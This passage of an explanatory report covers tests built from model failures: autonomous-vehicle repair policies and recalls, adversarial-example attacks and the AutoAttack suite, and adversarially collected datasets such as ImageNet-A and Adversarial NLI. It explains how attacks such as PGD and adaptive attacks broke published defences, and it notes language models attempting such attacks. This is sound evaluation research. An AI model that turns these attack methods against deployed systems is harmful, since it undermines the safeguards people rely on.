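where H_M is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after someone who collects a full set of coupons from packets with random contents. New coupons come quickly at first, but towards the end nearly every packet contains a duplicate.

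Now suppose that the M scenarios fall into K equal groups with a shared cause. The developer responds to each failure by trying to repair its whole group, which works with probability p_P. The same reasoning gives

expected rounds, whole groups = (K/p_P) · H_K

Take 1,000 scenarios in ten groups, and let a single repair work half the time but a group repair only one time in ten. H_1000 is about 7.49 and H_10 about 2.93, so the developer needs

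(1,000/0.5) · 7.49 ≈ 15,000 rounds one at a time, and (10/0.1) · 2.93 ≈ 290 rounds by groups.

Repairing the last few scenarios takes most of the 15,000 rounds. The first 900 repairs take about 4,600 rounds and the last 100 take about 10,400. The final scenario alone takes 2,000 on average.

The paper also gives formulas for the backlog, the scenarios that have caused a failure but don't yet have a working repair. With the same numbers, the two policies compare as follows.

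| | One scenario at a time | Whole groups |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rounds until all 1,000 work | about 15,000 | about 290 |
| Average number repaired after 290 rounds | 135 | 946 |
| Largest expected backlog | 250 | 32 |

In this model, a developer whose repair fails has to wait until the same scenario happens again on the road. A scenario library removes that wait because engineers can try again in simulation as often as they like. Each scenario then has to occur only once, which is the same as setting both probabilities to 1. This halves the expected number of rounds for single repairs to about 7,500 and reduces it to 29 for groups. The library cannot supply a scenario that nobody has encountered.

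### How far to trust the model

Chang and colleagues assume that all M scenarios are equally likely, but on real roads a few situations are common and many are rare. Suppose one scenario accounts for half of the failures and the other 999 share the rest. Repairing everything then takes even longer, about 30,000 rounds one failure at a time and 570 by groups. But the developer who repairs single failures fixes the common one after about four rounds on average, which halves the failure rate, while the developer who repairs groups needs about 18 rounds to fix it. A developer who wants fewer accidents soon may therefore do better with single repairs, even though repairing everything that way takes far longer.

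The grouping matters much more than the success rates. With ten groups, group repair would match single repairs even if it worked only once in about 500 attempts. At the original success rates, group repair takes fewer rounds as long as each group contains more than about four scenarios. If no scenarios group together (K = M), it would take 75,000 rounds, five times as many as single repairs. Chang and colleagues say that their method's performance then approaches that of the reactive baseline, but by their own formula it would be considerably worse.

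They also count rounds rather than hours of work, because each round requires people to investigate the failure, label data and review the release. Still, teaching a car to yield to every kind of public service vehicle is a bigger job than teaching it about one fire engine. In the worked example, group repair loses its advantage if each round takes more than about 51 times as much work as a round that repairs a single case.

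The model understates the benefits of both policies. It leaves out any benefit of a single repair to other scenarios, although retraining on a fire engine may well improve how the car handles an ambulance. It also treats a failed group repair as not fixing even the failure that prompted it.

Finally, the model assumes that a repaired scenario stays repaired. If each successful single repair instead had a 0.2 percent chance of breaking any given earlier one, progress would stop once 500 scenarios worked, because the average repair would then break one scenario for each one it fixed. A group repair that fixes 100 scenarios at once could make up for these losses more easily, unless the larger change also breaks more.

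A scenario library makes it more realistic to assume no forgetting under either policy, because the developer finds out before the cars go back on the road that an earlier repair no longer works.

### Finding the groups

Developers have to identify the groups before they can repair them. Chang and colleagues propose a "test space", a map of the conditions that a system should be able to handle. They would build it from written requirements, such as NHTSA guidance and California's driver's handbook, using language models to help extract the individual conditions. For example, a failure involving a fire engine parked across a highway at night might map to yielding to public service vehicles, caution near flashing lights and driving in poor visibility. The developer would then find the conditions where failures cluster and check how many training examples each one has. If a condition has few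 examples, the developer needs to add more, but if it has plenty, the model has learned badly from them.

Chang and colleagues have not built this system. They list six open problems, including how to find all the relevant conditions and how to represent them mathematically. Their evidence is the model and the example, and they report no experiment on a driving system.

The Waymo record also suggests that a map of conditions can miss conflicts between requirements. Waymo's software already had rules about school buses, and drivers' handbooks cover them too, so such a map would have included them. The trouble came from a conflict between staying stopped for the bus and keeping out of its way. In the model, each scenario has a single cause, so the model cannot represent such conflicts. A developer could test pairs of conditions, but 100 conditions make 4,950 pairs, before counting variations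 in distance or light.

Groups of related faults are also easier to see afterwards. In May 2026, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) stated that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. A month later Waymo (2026) decided on another recall because its cars mishandled construction zones on freeways, sometimes because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The school-bus and construction faults could belong to one group, in which a competing aim overrides a good reason to stop. But in November 2025 an engineer might just as reasonably have classed the school-bus fault under school buses, or under vehicles with flashing lights, and tested nothing that resembled a construction zone.

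### The case for repairing incidents

Chang and colleagues accept that repairing single incidents is fast and cheap, and that an urgent failure needs a targeted fix. Waymo began rolling out its repair six days after deciding to release it, and its cars had the repair eight weeks after the first known case. It would have been hard to justify leaving the fault in place while engineers worked out a general theory of stopping. Chang and colleagues also accept that single repairs may be enough when the possible failures are few and can be listed, or when they have little in common.

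A specific repair is also easier to audit. Waymo told NHTSA which behaviour it had changed, in which versions and by what date, so NHTSA could count the incidents before and after that date and ask why so many came after it. If Waymo had said only that it had improved how its cars yield to public service vehicles, NHTSA would have had much less to check. The tests OpenAI built from its own incidents are also easier to audit, at least for people who can see the results.

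The two approaches combine fairly easily. A developer can repair the reported failure immediately, add it to the library and then try to repair the class it seems to belong to. After a fire-engine crash, for example, the engineers would test whether the class is real by writing held-out scenarios with school buses, ambulances and tow trucks and running them before and after the fire-engine repair. If the car improves on all of them, the vehicles belong to one class and the repair has generalised. If it improves only on fire engines, the developer learns this in simulation rather than on the road.

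## Defences against adversarial examples and the standard attack suite

The failures in Waymo's scenario library came from the road, but researchers who study image classifiers often produce failures deliberately. They take a photograph that a classifier labels correctly and change its colours so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet the classifier now labels it wrongly. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Researchers have proposed many defences, which are ways of building or training a classifier to withstand such changes. Because a defence is a research method, the decision is whether other researchers should believe that it works. It has to be tested against a permanent set of attacks, which are programs that search for adversarial examples.

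### Robust accuracy

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define the terms as follows. Let x be an image with the correct label y, and let f(x)_c be the score that the classifier gives to label c. A change δ to the image is a successful attack if

argmax_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

In an adversarial example, a wrong label gets the highest score, and no colour value differs from the original image by more than ε. Most of the work uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with ε set at 8/255, so each colour value can change by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

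Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly for every permitted δ. Nobody can check every δ, because a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values with up to 17 permitted settings each, which allows up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes that bound too high. Proofs can supply a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues leave these bounds out because they often greatly underestimate robustness.

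The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It assumes that the attacker has a full copy of the classifier and can compute the gradient, which shows for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would make the correct label less likely. Each round takes a small step η in that direction:

x_new = P(x_old + η · sign(gradient))

P moves any value that exceeds the limit back inside it. After many rounds, an ordinary classifier has almost always changed its answer. The standard model on RobustBench's leaderboard in 2020 labelled 94.78 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but it labelled none correctly once an attacker could alter them.

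### Defences that fell when others tested them

For years, researchers chose the attacks used to test their own defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless to an attacker. The paper's attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

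One of these, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. At ten levels, both 0.61 and 0.69 become 1111110000. A small change therefore usually leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, even though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues ran the real classifier forwards but computed the gradient with a smooth approximation of the encoding. The strongest version of the defence had a reported robust accuracy of 80 percent, and the new attack reduced it to 30 percent.

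That version also used adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47 percent, so adding the encoding made the classifier worse.

The same case shows why a lasting suite has to store attack methods rather than altered images. Adversarial examples made for a different classifier reduced the thermometer defence's accuracy only to 67 percent, so a fixed set of such images would have made the defence look more than twice as robust as it was. Photographs collected because models misread them can be reused unchanged for every model, but adversarial examples have to be tailored to the classifier they are meant to fool.

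Athalye and colleagues urged researchers to use adaptive attacks, which a tester designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Within two years, nearly every new defence came with one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got round all 13 of the recent defences they tested from leading conferences, although almost all the original papers had included an adaptive attack. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but did not drop any after seeing the results. For 12 of the defences, the original researchers confirmed that the new attacks worked.

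In one case, Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to hold. It gives each label its own detector, so if the classifier labels an image "truck", the truck detector must also accept it. The original paper's attack tried to raise the scores of the wrong labels' detectors in general. This wasted much of the permitted change to the image, because an attacker only has to fool the detector for the label the classifier gives. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong label at a time, pushed the classifier towards it and then tried to fool that label's detector. Robust accuracy fell from 30 to 11 percent, with the detectors set to reject 5 percent of unaltered images.

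This mistake is easy to make in good faith, because someone who hopes a defence works has little reason to look for a better attack when one fails.

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of a useless gradient, such as random guessing finding adversarial examples that PGD misses, and warned that the list might be incomplete. According to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022), researchers still began to treat the absence of these signs as sufficient proof that a defence's gradients were useful, but some defences with useless gradients show none of them.

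### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein wanted a test that required no judgement from the person running it. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), they traced many bad evaluations to two weaknesses in PGD.

The first is the fixed step size, which the tester has to choose. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps made progress or if the search has stalled.

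The other weakness is the loss, the quantity that the attack tries to increase. PGD normally uses cross-entropy, which depends on the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Suppose the three highest scores are 10, 6 and 2, with the correct label first. Its probability is about 98 percent, and the gradient is usable. If the developer multiplies every score by 100, no label changes, but the probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 and the gradient to zero. PGD then finds nothing. Croce and Hein use a ratio of differences instead:

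loss = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Here z_y is the score of the correct label. The loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, and multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.5.

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with a version of the new loss that aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
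- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses only the classifier's scores, not its gradient.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The table shows why one attack is not enough. It gives the robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, of three defences from the study under each attack.

| Defence | Authors' claim | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, new loss | FAB | Square | All four |
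|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| A replacement training loss | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

A tester who used only cross-entropy would have put the replacement loss's robust accuracy at 89.5 percent, when it is actually zero. K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, which makes the gradient erratic. FAB left the accuracy of k-winners-take-all at 79.3 percent, the same as on unaltered photographs.

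Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 deterministic classifiers. In 48 cases the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight. In the remaining case it was 0.03 points higher, but the original paper had used an attack that needed far more computation. A modified suite also lowered the figures for all nine randomised classifiers in the study. Several defences that had been reported as the best to date were weaker than the adversarial training of 2018.

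### How RobustBench admits a defence

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built on AutoAttack. It has no pass mark, and in 2020 it listed four published defences with robust accuracies below 2 percent. Its rules can, however, exclude defences that AutoAttack cannot measure properly. A classifier qualifies only if its gradients are generally non-zero, it always gives the same answer for the same image, and it runs no optimisation procedure while classifying. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable figures to admitting every defence.

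Researchers who submit a defence also need a public paper and have to hand over the trained model. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves, so the researchers can't choose an easier test. Those who supply only their own AutoAttack results get a temporary entry marked "unverified".

The suite can still be wrong about a classifier that meets all the conditions, so AutoAttack includes a warning. Square Attack uses less information than the gradient-based attacks and should rarely beat them. If it lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below their result, the leaderboard flags the entry as potentially unreliable. Croce and colleagues added this rule because of k-winners-take-all. AutoAttack had removed most of the exaggeration in that defence's original robust accuracy, but its own figure of 18.5 percent was still too high. It fell to 7.4 percent when they ran Square Attack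 from 30 random starting points instead of one.

For such cases the leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated. A more recent entry uses MeanSparse, a component that its developers added to an existing classifier for CIFAR-100, a version of the collection with 100 classes. Under AutoAttack, RobustBench gives the original classifier 42.67 percent and the one with MeanSparse 44.78 percent. But an attack that approximates the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did in 2018, reduces the version with MeanSparse to 42.25 percent. The lowest figure for the original is 42.66 percent, so it ranks above the version with MeanSparse, the reverse of their order under AutoAttack alone.

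### The case for a fixed suite and the case against

The main argument for a fixed suite is that its results are comparable. If two teams each design an attack against their own defence, one may score higher because its defence is better or because its attack is weaker. AutoAttack gives everyone the same test and takes about as much computation as authors had typically used for their own attacks. Running it would also have corrected nearly every figure in Croce and Hein's study without anyone tailoring the attack to the particular defence. They argue that it should be the minimum test for a new defence, but do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

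Tramèr and colleagues object that for any given attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it and is still not robust. For example, multiplying a classifier's output scores by 100 defeats PGD with cross-entropy but adds no robustness. A training method can do the same by accident if it produces very large scores. AutoAttack's new loss removes this loophole, but researchers who keep adjusting a defence until its AutoAttack score rises may find another without realising it. Four of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied had also been tested with AutoAttack, which only partly broke two that they broke completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious images.

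A large set of test images does not show how well a defence would resist attacks outside the suite. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so chance alone shifts a score by no more than about one percentage point either way, ignoring the risk of overfitting from years of reusing the same images. That margin of error applies to untested images but not to untried attacks, because the four attacks in the suite are not a random sample of all possible attacks.

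Both sides see a use for fixed tests and adaptive attacks. Croce and colleagues invite adaptive attacks on every entry and publish the results. Tramèr and colleagues want authors to include a fixed test as a basic check, but to put it in an appendix and concentrate on attacks designed for their own defence. The two sides disagree mostly about how much a good AutoAttack score is worth by itself. RobustBench claimed in 2020 that it could estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks if it restricted the entries, but its later documentation says "mostly without" them.

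The MeanSparse result supports the more cautious wording. For a new kind of defence, the suite can disprove a claim, but passing it is only weak evidence for the claim. Work on defences for language models has similarly found that success against a fixed set of known attacks is little evidence that a defence will withstand attackers who adapt.

The best evidence for a defence is a long record of failed attempts to break it. An adversarially trained classifier kept 47 percent accuracy under attack in the 2018 study and 44 percent under AutoAttack two years later. By then many researchers had tried new attacks on that classifier, and its accuracy under the two strongest differed by only 0.03 percentage points. Its true robust accuracy could still be lower, but probably not by much.

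Even an exact figure would apply only to one kind of change. Athalye and colleagues note that training against small changes to every colour value gives limited protection against other kinds. Croce and colleagues found that classifiers with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on corrupted photographs and on new photographs from other sources, though this may be partly because they often had higher ordinary accuracy as well. Many of these classifiers were worse than ordinary ones at detecting that an image belonged to none of their classes. Croce and colleagues state that a good result on their leaderboard does not guarantee safety in actual use.

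### Where the suite stands in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls it the de facto standard. RobustBench has changed more slowly. As of August 2025, its code had last changed in March of that year, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In a copy of the leaderboard from April 2026, the top classifier for CIFAR-100 dates from 2023. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy rose from 65.87 percent in late 2020 to 71.07 percent for a classifier published in 2023, so the test is far from saturated. The 71.07 percent figure comes from an older copy of the leaderboard on the website of Carlini, who worked on both studies of broken defences.

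Researchers don't always run the whole suite. For *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a team with limited computing power left out FAB and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40. Its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's, which is more than the 0.38 points between the top two CIFAR-10 classifiers in Carlini's copy. The team omitted FAB because it was less effective on the classifiers they tested, which is reasonable for familiar designs. But in Croce and Hein's study, FAB was the strongest single attack on several defences, and a tester cannot know in advance whether the same will be true of a new one.

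Other critics accept the suite but question what the leaderboard compares. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) notes that entries differ in network design, training budget and the use of large sets of synthetic images. The CIFAR-100 leader, for example, was trained on 50 million synthetic images. A high position therefore shows that a classifier is robust, but not whether the defence method made it so. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds ordinary classifiers for comparison, to show how much a defence reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The gap in accuracy has narrowed but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

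*Adversarial Frontiers* criticises testing at a single perturbation limit such as 8/255, because an attack's failure can then be mistaken for robustness in the classifier. It recommends measuring how accuracy falls as the limit rises. If accuracy stays high even when the attacker is allowed to change the image beyond recognition, the attack is faulty.

The recommended practice is still to test a defence with both a standard attack suite and an adaptive attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist that includes a diverse set of attacks, a check that each attack has run long enough, and an adaptive attack. AutoAttack covers the first two, but someone, preferably not the people who proposed the defence, still has to design the adaptive attack.

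Tramèr and colleagues thought that no automated tool could carry out adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, 2025) tested whether language models could. Claude Opus 4 broke 79 percent of defences written in the style of security-competition exercises, but only 30 percent of those in real research code. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75 percent of the exercises and 13 percent of the real defences. Both models are now well behind the best available. If newer ones can successfully attack most real defences, a leaderboard could require an adaptive attack for every entry at little extra cost, although a model's failed attack would be no stronger evidence of robustness than a person's.

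## Images and sentences chosen because a model got them wrong

ImageNet-A and Adversarial NLI are the same test for every model, unlike an attack suite. Researchers built ImageNet-A from photographs, and Adversarial NLI from pairs of texts, that an earlier model got wrong. The experiments on both date from 2019 to 2021, so their scores are no guide to how today's far stronger models would do. Both sets are also public, so newer models may have trained on them. The experiments still show how a test built from one model's mistakes distorts comparisons between models, which is a problem for any set of hard cases.

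### Photographs that two classifiers got wrong

ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and ResNet-50 is a widely used classifier. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, chose 200 of the classes in which a mistake would be glaring, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. They then built ImageNet-A in four steps:

1. They downloaded photographs of each class from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, where users had already labelled them.
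2. Two ResNet-50s classified ten crops of every photograph. The researchers threw a photograph out if either classifier got even one crop right or gave the correct class more than 15 percent confidence.
3. They kept at most 15 examples of any one confusion, because a few, such as Persian cat and lynx, came up far too often.
4. They picked clear photographs by hand, each showing only one of the classes.

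Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the second step, 1,452 after the third and 80 after the fourth. The finished set has 7,500 images. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people label about 90 percent of them correctly, roughly the rate ordinary classifiers achieve on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
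| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50 with about ten times the training data | 11.4% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

None of these classifiers took part in the filtering, so the photographs expose weaknesses that many designs shared. Some classifiers relied on the background, for example by associating snow with shovels. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that better designs are a promising way to make classifiers more robust. DeiT-base, which did best, works differently from a ResNet, so part of its advantage may come from making different mistakes rather than fewer. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because AlexNet also differs from ResNet-50 and did worse, while Res2Net-152 closely resembles it and did much better.

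### Statements written to fool a model

In natural language inference, or NLI, a model reads a passage and classifies a statement as definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people online to write statements that a model would get wrong. Each writer received a passage and a target answer, wrote a statement to match and immediately saw the model's answer. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.

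Other people then judged every statement that had fooled the model. The researchers kept a statement for testing only if at least two of these judges agreed with the writer. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and had the writers try to fool it. The writers worked against BERT in round 1 and several copies of a better model, RoBERTa, in rounds 2 and 3. Round 3 also added news, fiction and court transcripts to the Wikipedia passages. The three test sets have 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 pairs, and the training set has about 163,000.

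In round 1 the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7 percent of statements, but the checkers confirmed an error by the model on only 18.3 percent. In rounds 2 and 3 they confirmed only about half of the apparent errors. A developer who adds every apparent failure to a hard-case set without having someone else check it may therefore be storing many bad questions.

Checked answers can also go out of date. One accepted statement is that the film *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The original came out in 1978 and the remake in 2004, so the statement was correct when the writer submitted it in 2019, but the stored answer has been wrong since 2020.

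The table gives the percentage of correct answers by round. Guessing would get about 33 percent on each. The last column gives scores on an ordinary NLI test, one not designed to fool models.

| Model and training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary data | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary data | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| BERT, plus all three rounds | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
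| XLNet, plus all three rounds | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa, plus all three rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |

### How the selection model distorts the ranking

BERT was the selection model for round 1, and the researchers kept only the pairs it got wrong, so its score of zero on that round doesn't measure anything. The selection models for the later rounds scored 19.3 and 20.4 percent on their own rounds. They scored above zero only because a statement was kept if just one of several copies of the model got it wrong.

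Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 40 that both get wrong. On a test made from the first model's errors, the first model scores zero and the second scores 60 percent. The scores are reversed if the test is made from the second model's errors, although the two models are equally accurate on the original 1,000 questions.

Real models show the same effect. With the same ordinary training, RoBERTa beat BERT by 48 points on round 1, which people wrote to fool BERT. BERT beat RoBERTa by 3.5 and 6.7 points on the two rounds written to fool RoBERTa, even though RoBERTa was better on the ordinary test. This RoBERTa had less training than the RoBERTa models that the writers were trying to fool, so the penalty extends to similar models. XLNet, which no writer was trying to fool, trailed RoBERTa in round 1 and led it in the other two, though its lead in round 2 is small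 enough to be chance.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this more systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using a filtering program instead of human writers. The program trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of random portions of the data, then removes the examples that most of the classifiers get right. It repeats this until few easy examples remain. They filtered four language tests separately with each of 18 models, then scored all 18 models on every filtered set.

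Stronger selection models produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80 and 90 percent on one full natural language inference (NLI) test, but none exceeded 45 percent on the version filtered by the strongest selection model. Models that shared a selection model's starting point did disproportionately badly, but even with those left out, the ranking changed with the choice of selection model.

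Part of the instability is probably noise, because a few answers can change the order when every model scores between 35 and 45 percent. On the two commonsense tests, where scores stayed further above chance, the stronger models still tended to rank higher. Filtering also kept an unusually large share of the examples on which human annotators disagreed, so the comparison depended heavily on the most disputable answers. (Faulty answers have also turned up often among the hard items of a well-known coding test.) Phang and colleagues found similar signs of bias in Adversarial NLI and one other human-written set, but two sets are too few for a firm conclusion.

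Developers usually choose cases that the previous version of their own model got wrong. A new version can score much higher on those cases just by making different mistakes, and a competitor's model may look better than it is for the same reason. The same objection applies to OpenAI's hard prompts.

### Failures that were only bad luck

A model can seem to improve on its own failures without changing. Suppose it fails any prompt 5 percent of the time, by chance. A tester runs 2,000 prompts, collects the roughly 100 that fail, and runs those again. The same model now passes about 95 of them. Anyone who used the first run as the baseline would report a rise in the pass rate from zero to 95 percent.

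A result that is extreme partly through luck tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, because the luck doesn't repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Most collections mix chance failures with real weaknesses. Suppose a model fails 80 percent of the time on 100 hard prompts and 5 percent of the time on 9,900 others. One run produces about 80 failures on the hard prompts and 495 on the rest, so only 14 percent of the collected failures reflect a real weakness. Testing each prompt repeatedly before admitting it raises this share considerably, as the table shows.

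| A prompt enters the set after | Hard prompts | Other prompts | Share the unchanged model passes next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| one failure | 80 | 495 | 85% |
| two failures in two runs | 64 | 25 | 41% |
| three failures in three runs | 51 | 1 | 22% |

Repeating the tests adds only about 660 runs to the original 10,000, because the tester reruns only the prompts that have failed so far. But the strictest rule loses about half of the hard prompts, so it would be a poor choice for dangerous failures, where even an occasional one matters. The old version also needs a fresh run after the set is complete, because its true score on prompts it failed three times in a row is 22 percent, not zero (last column).

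ImageNet-A includes an image only if two classifiers got all ten crops of it wrong. A newly trained ResNet-50 got only 2.2 percent of the images right. Round 1 of Adversarial NLI had a looser rule, under which BERT had to get an example wrong only once. BERT's score on that round rose from zero to 44 percent after it trained on the round's other examples, but some of the rise might have come from retraining alone. Nie and colleagues do not report a score for a BERT retrained without the new examples, which would have shown how much.

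Matched controls are another remedy. For each failure, the tester keeps a prompt of the same kind, length and source that the model passed, and runs both again. In the first example, the old failures and the controls would both pass about 95 percent of the time, which would show that nothing was special about the failures. If the model had a real weakness, the old failures would still pass less often than the controls. The controls also reveal negative flips among similar cases.

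A developer needs several selection models of different designs to remove the bias against the selection model, because repeated trials and controls do not remove it. Hendrycks and colleagues used two ResNet-50s, and Nie and colleagues used copies of RoBERTa in the later rounds, so the models in each group probably shared many weaknesses. Nie and colleagues say a more varied group would be easy to add. However, if a case is kept only when every model in the group gets it wrong, the developer will collect more faulty cases, because every good model is marked wrong when the stored answer is wrong. It may be better to take an equal number of failures from each model and report the scores separately.

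### Training on the failures

In some experiments, training on the failures developers had collected barely improved results on other hard cases. A ResNet-50 trained on four fifths of ImageNet-A still classified less than 2 percent of the remaining fifth correctly. Training on round 1 of Adversarial NLI raised BERT's score on round 3 only from 28.8 to 29.3 percent.

Training on these examples helped more when the new test needed a skill that the writers had targeted. About a third of the examples in the first two rounds depended on numbers or dates, and training on all three rounds raised RoBERTa's score on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62 to 81 percent. Its scores on negation hardly changed. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) describes how writers settle on the kinds of reasoning that the current model gets wrong, so the choice of model also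 affects which skills can be learned from the data.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 741 paid workers to write questions meant to fool the model BERT, questions meant to fool the model ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups saw the same Wikipedia passages. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on about 11,300 questions.

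| Training questions | Earlier test written to fool BERT | Biomedical test | News test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 30.2% | 35.6% | 33.8% |
| Random sample from the same writers | 31.3% | 40.4% | 39.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 20.0% | 41.3% | 44.0% |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial questions but mostly worsened them elsewhere. When BERT was trained on ordinary questions, it did significantly better on nine of 12 outside tests than when it was trained on adversarial questions that had fooled a model, and by more than ten points on six of them. One of the exceptions was DROP, which was also built adversarially.

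The questions that had fooled the model also made worse training data than a random sample from the same writers. One likely reason is that they covered a narrower range. In one validation set, only 50 of them began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary questions, perhaps because BERT was already good at dates. Bad labels may be another reason. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions, and in Adversarial NLI many apparent failures were not confirmed when checked.

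Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round was too few. They ran 20 rounds of NLI data collection on ten passages, with three groups of writers. One group saw no model, one tried to fool a model that never changed, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, and other workers checked them all. For the final test, experts wrote about 1,000 new statements on the same passages without trying to fool a model.

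Ordinary statements gave the best results for the first four rounds, but by round 20 the model trained on the third group's statements made 26 percent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. It got 84.4 percent right, which implies about 79 percent for the model trained on ordinary statements. People got 93.2 percent right. The adversarial statements each cost about twice as much but were still better value. ALBERT, a newer model, also did better with them, getting 85.8 percent right compared with 83.1 percent with ordinary statements.

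The two studies conflict less than it seems. Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round and tested mostly on other kinds of text, whereas Wallace and colleagues ran many rounds and tested on the ten passages they had trained on. On two outside NLI tests, all of Wallace and colleagues' models, including the starting model, did about equally well. So there is decent evidence that collecting failures from each new version of a model can improve it on familiar material, but neither study shows a general benefit on unfamiliar material.

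### The argument over Dynabench

*Dynabench* (2021) introduced the Dynabench online platform, where people try to fool the best current models in repeated rounds. The hypothesis behind it is that the field will progress faster this way than with fixed tests. Fixed tests saturate, and models can score well on them by exploiting quirks in the data, without having the skill being tested. When models master one round of Dynabench, people can write another. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a service that runs the submitted models itself, so nobody has to trust the developers' own scores. *Dynatask* (2022) added a library for creating new tasks.

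Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, accept these complaints about fixed tests but reject the remedy of building a test from one model's failures. They mainly object that such a test rewards models that are "different without being better". A researcher could even make a model different on purpose by avoiding the data used to train the model that selected the examples. The test also omits whatever the selection model does well, so a new model could lose those skills without anyone noticing. Any imperfect model would score zero on a test made entirely of its own errors, so a low score doesn't prove that a model is bad.

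Bowman and Dahl would prefer larger, harder and better-checked tests that cover the whole task, but the size needed is a problem. They estimate that detecting an improvement in accuracy from 98 to 98.1 percent takes about a hundred times as much data as detecting one from 80 to 81 percent. The usual formula for two models tested on separate samples gives a factor of about 12, since the number of examples grows with p(1 − p)/d² for accuracy p and difference d. Even 12 times as much data would need a lot of expert checking, and a set of hard cases can find many more errors for the same effort.

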